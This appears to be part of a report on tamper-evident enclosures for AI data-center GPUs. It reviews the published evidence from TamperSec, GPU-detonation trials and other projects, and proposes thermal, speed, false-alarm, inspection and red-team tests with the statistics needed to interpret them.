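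The same notice was for an engineer to design the sensor layers, conductive tracks and shielding, and to test them under heat and electromagnetic interference. Much of the design and testing was therefore still to be done. Another advertisement, TamperSec's *Cofounder*, mentions interest from government bodies, philanthropic funders and AI safety researchers, but no customers or test results. The company does not appear to have published any measurements.

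Cankaya and colleagues cite "Happel, 2026" on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators. Their reference list shows that this source is TamperSec's website rather than a research paper, so it is not independent evidence that the enclosure works.

Another project, listed in the PL Network directory, is designing open, tamper-proof computing hardware, including GPUs, that would check compliance with rules locally and disable itself after a violation. The project reports that it has raised philanthropic seed funding and demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. A demonstration can show that a mechanism works once under conditions its designers chose, but the directory entry includes no detection rates, false-alarm rates or measurements of GPU speed.

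The most detailed published results are about destroying the chip rather than detecting an intruder. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a summary of a conference talk, describes eight trials of explosive charges on the Nvidia P100, a data-center GPU from 2016. Four trials destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation funded the work.

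The trials don't support the summary's claim that the approach is reliable and "suitable for immediate deployment". The setup changed from trial to trial, and the version closest to a finished product was tested only once, successfully. One success is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent. The summary lists the protective container, which would make the device safe to handle and transport, as future work. None of the trials included an enclosure or a tamper sensor.

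| Project | Aim | Published result | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| TamperSec | Enclosures around AI chips | None | Detection, false alarms, cooling and speed |
| Project in PL Network's directory | Open hardware that enforces rules and resists tampering | Prototype demonstrations, by its own account | Measurements of any kind |
| Trials presented at BSides Las Vegas | Destroying a GPU after tampering | Chip destroyed in four of eight trials | Repeatability, a current GPU and a link to sensors |
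| ENFORCER R1 | A computer that erases its keys after tampering | Level 4 certificate, now past its expiry date | Use with GPUs and at high power |
| Radio sensor of Staat and colleagues | Detecting objects inside a server | Ten days in a working server without GPUs | A GPU server and attackers from outside the team |

The original flexHEG memo predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. A year after that date, nobody appears to have published an independent test of a tamper-sensing enclosure on a data-center GPU. Companies or governments may have run such tests privately, and Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of more advanced US government work on hardware security.

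### How much work remains

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data-center accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. A team of five could do this in five months to two years. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, it would cost $0.5 million to $2.5 million. They expect the guarantee processor to take 12 to 44 person-years and the whole flexHEG effort to cost $10 million to $100 million.

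The estimate for the enclosure is low because the project would rely on proven methods such as seals, locks and cameras. The team would first study how data centers secure and maintain their hardware, then choose a design and test it in realistic conditions. Petrie and Aarne want the project to produce evidence that the enclosure is secure and doesn't disrupt operations much, ideally from a red team (specialists hired to attack it).

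Petrie and Aarne don't break the estimate down further, and it excludes an enclosure that can stop a state from openly breaking a promise. They would make that a separate project if a promising approach emerged, and think governments with access to classified research might be better placed to judge whether it is feasible. They give tamper resistance a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights.

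### A test plan

The first test should be thermal, because an enclosure that overheats the GPUs is unusable however secure it is. Testers would run the same server at full power with and without the enclosure, at the highest air or water temperature the manufacturer allows, and record the temperature and clock speed of the hottest GPU. They would repeat the test with a failed fan or pump and with partly clogged foam.

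The second test compares the speed of real training and inference jobs. If runs vary with a standard deviation *s*, and testers do *m* runs with the enclosure and *m* without, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference is about

1.96·*s*·√(2/*m*)

Suppose the speed varies by 1 percent between runs and the testers want to measure the slowdown to within half a percentage point. They need 31 runs with the enclosure and 31 without, which take 31 hours in total if each run lasts half an hour. They should alternate between the two, because Meta's throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. If removing the enclosure takes too long, they could compare a group of servers that has enclosures with one that doesn't, then swap the enclosures to the other group and repeat the test. The jobs must also run across many servers, or the test will miss any delay from the encrypting network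 cards.

Counting false alarms takes much longer. Testers could put enclosures on 100 working servers for six months, with any destructive circuit disconnected, which gives 50 enclosure-years. If there are no false alarms, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.06 per enclosure per year, or about one every 17 years. That would be good enough for an enclosure that temporarily blocks its GPUs, but far from good enough for one that destroys them. The testers must set the alarm threshold before the trial, which should include power cuts, software updates, nearby repairs and the hottest weeks of the year. The servers can keep doing paid work, so most of the cost is for enclosures and staff.

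Service drills would show whether the enclosure survives ordinary maintenance. Technicians who didn't design the enclosure would replace a GPU, a fan and a network card, then reseal the server. Testers would record the time taken and any mistakes. In some drills, a tester would secretly supply an altered part to see whether the inspectors noticed it.

The inspectors also need a blind test, in which testers give them altered and intact enclosures in random order without saying how many were altered. If the inspectors catch all of 60 altered units, their miss rate for alterations of that kind is probably below 5 percent. Proving that they rarely accuse an honest operator is harder. To keep false findings rare in a sample of 300, they must misjudge fewer than one intact enclosure in 5,800. To show that they meet this rate, they would have to examine about 17,400 intact enclosures without a mistake,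 which no pilot project is likely to do.

Red-team testing should come last, because it may destroy the hardware. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator should choose the team's members or decide what it publishes. The team needs the full design, several enclosures to practise on and enough time to learn from its failures. It should examine the software and assembly as well as the sensors. Harrison and colleagues found that recent research on protecting circuit boards rarely discusses implementation errors, which can ruin a design that otherwise looks sound.

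### What a record without breaches proves

Suppose a red team attacks *n* enclosures and fails every time. If each attempt had the same probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of *n* failures would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5 percent:

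(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 30 failed attempts, the upper bound on the breach rate is about 10 percent, and after 300 it is about 1 percent.

This works for random events such as false alarms, but not for an attacker who learns. A team might fail on 30 enclosures, learning more about the design each time, and then find a method that works nine times out of ten. The formula would put the breach rate below 10 percent after those 30 failures, but with the new method the team could breach any enclosure of the same design 90 percent of the time.

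Giving one enclosure to each of 30 separate teams would make the attempts more independent, but the result would apply only to teams with similar skills, time and money. It would be weak evidence of how well the enclosure would resist a state with hundreds of specialists who can practise for years.

A more useful result is the cost of an attack. If a team spends *F* to develop a method and then *c* on each enclosure, opening *N* enclosures costs

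*F* + *c*·*N*

Suppose each GPU has its own enclosure, and developing a method to open one costs $5 million. If opening each further enclosure costs $2,000, opening 2,048, enough for DeepSeek's training run, costs about $9 million in total. For a design that costs $50,000 per enclosure to open, the total is about $107 million. The two designs would look equally strong in a test that ended with the first breach. The red team should therefore continue after its first success and open perhaps ten more enclosures, recording the time, the cost and how many the inspectors notice.

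Petrie and Aarne cannot estimate this cost per device, though they think states could probably get past the best enclosures. They are right to be cautious, since the lack of a public breach is weak evidence of security. A state that had broken an IBM or Private Machines device would have good reason to keep it secret. But their conclusion is also a judgement, and no published test shows how many enclosures a state could open in a year.

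### Secret and open designs

Manufacturers of secure hardware usually keep their designs secret. IBM (2023) published a 54-page security policy for the 4770, and the policy for the R1 is 58 pages long, but Petrie and Aarne found little public information about how either company's devices resist tampering. They think secrecy is common because attackers have a bigger advantage in hardware than in cryptography.

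There is a good practical argument for secrecy. A software company can often fix a flaw within days by sending out an update, but if someone publishes a flaw in the wall of an enclosure, technicians may have to visit every server, and attackers can use the flaw on any server not yet fixed. Secrecy also forces a thief who has only a few minutes with a server to work without a plan.

Secrecy is much less useful against an operator, which has the enclosures in its own building and can take one apart. Secrecy also makes it harder for the operator to check for hidden listening devices, which is one reason Petrie and Aarne want an open-source design. Götte and Scheuermann showed that secure hardware can be developed openly, at least as a prototype, by publishing the principles of their rotating mesh and an analysis of its weaknesses.

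Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An enclosure can partly follow this rule if its security depends on features that differ from unit to unit, such as the scratches on a seal or the capacitances of a PUF. An attacker who knew the design would still have to reproduce the random features of each unit. However, knowing where the sensors are may help an attacker avoid them.

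A cloud customer who mainly fears outside thieves may reasonably accept a secret design that an independent laboratory has tested. Rival states would need an open design, because neither will install hardware it can't inspect, and each has to assume that the other knows the design. Even with an open design, the red team could delay publishing its methods until the manufacturer had fixed the flaws, as software researchers often do. But it should immediately publish the time and cost of its attacks and the number of enclosures it opened, because the verifier needs those figures to decide how much to trust the enclosures already in use.
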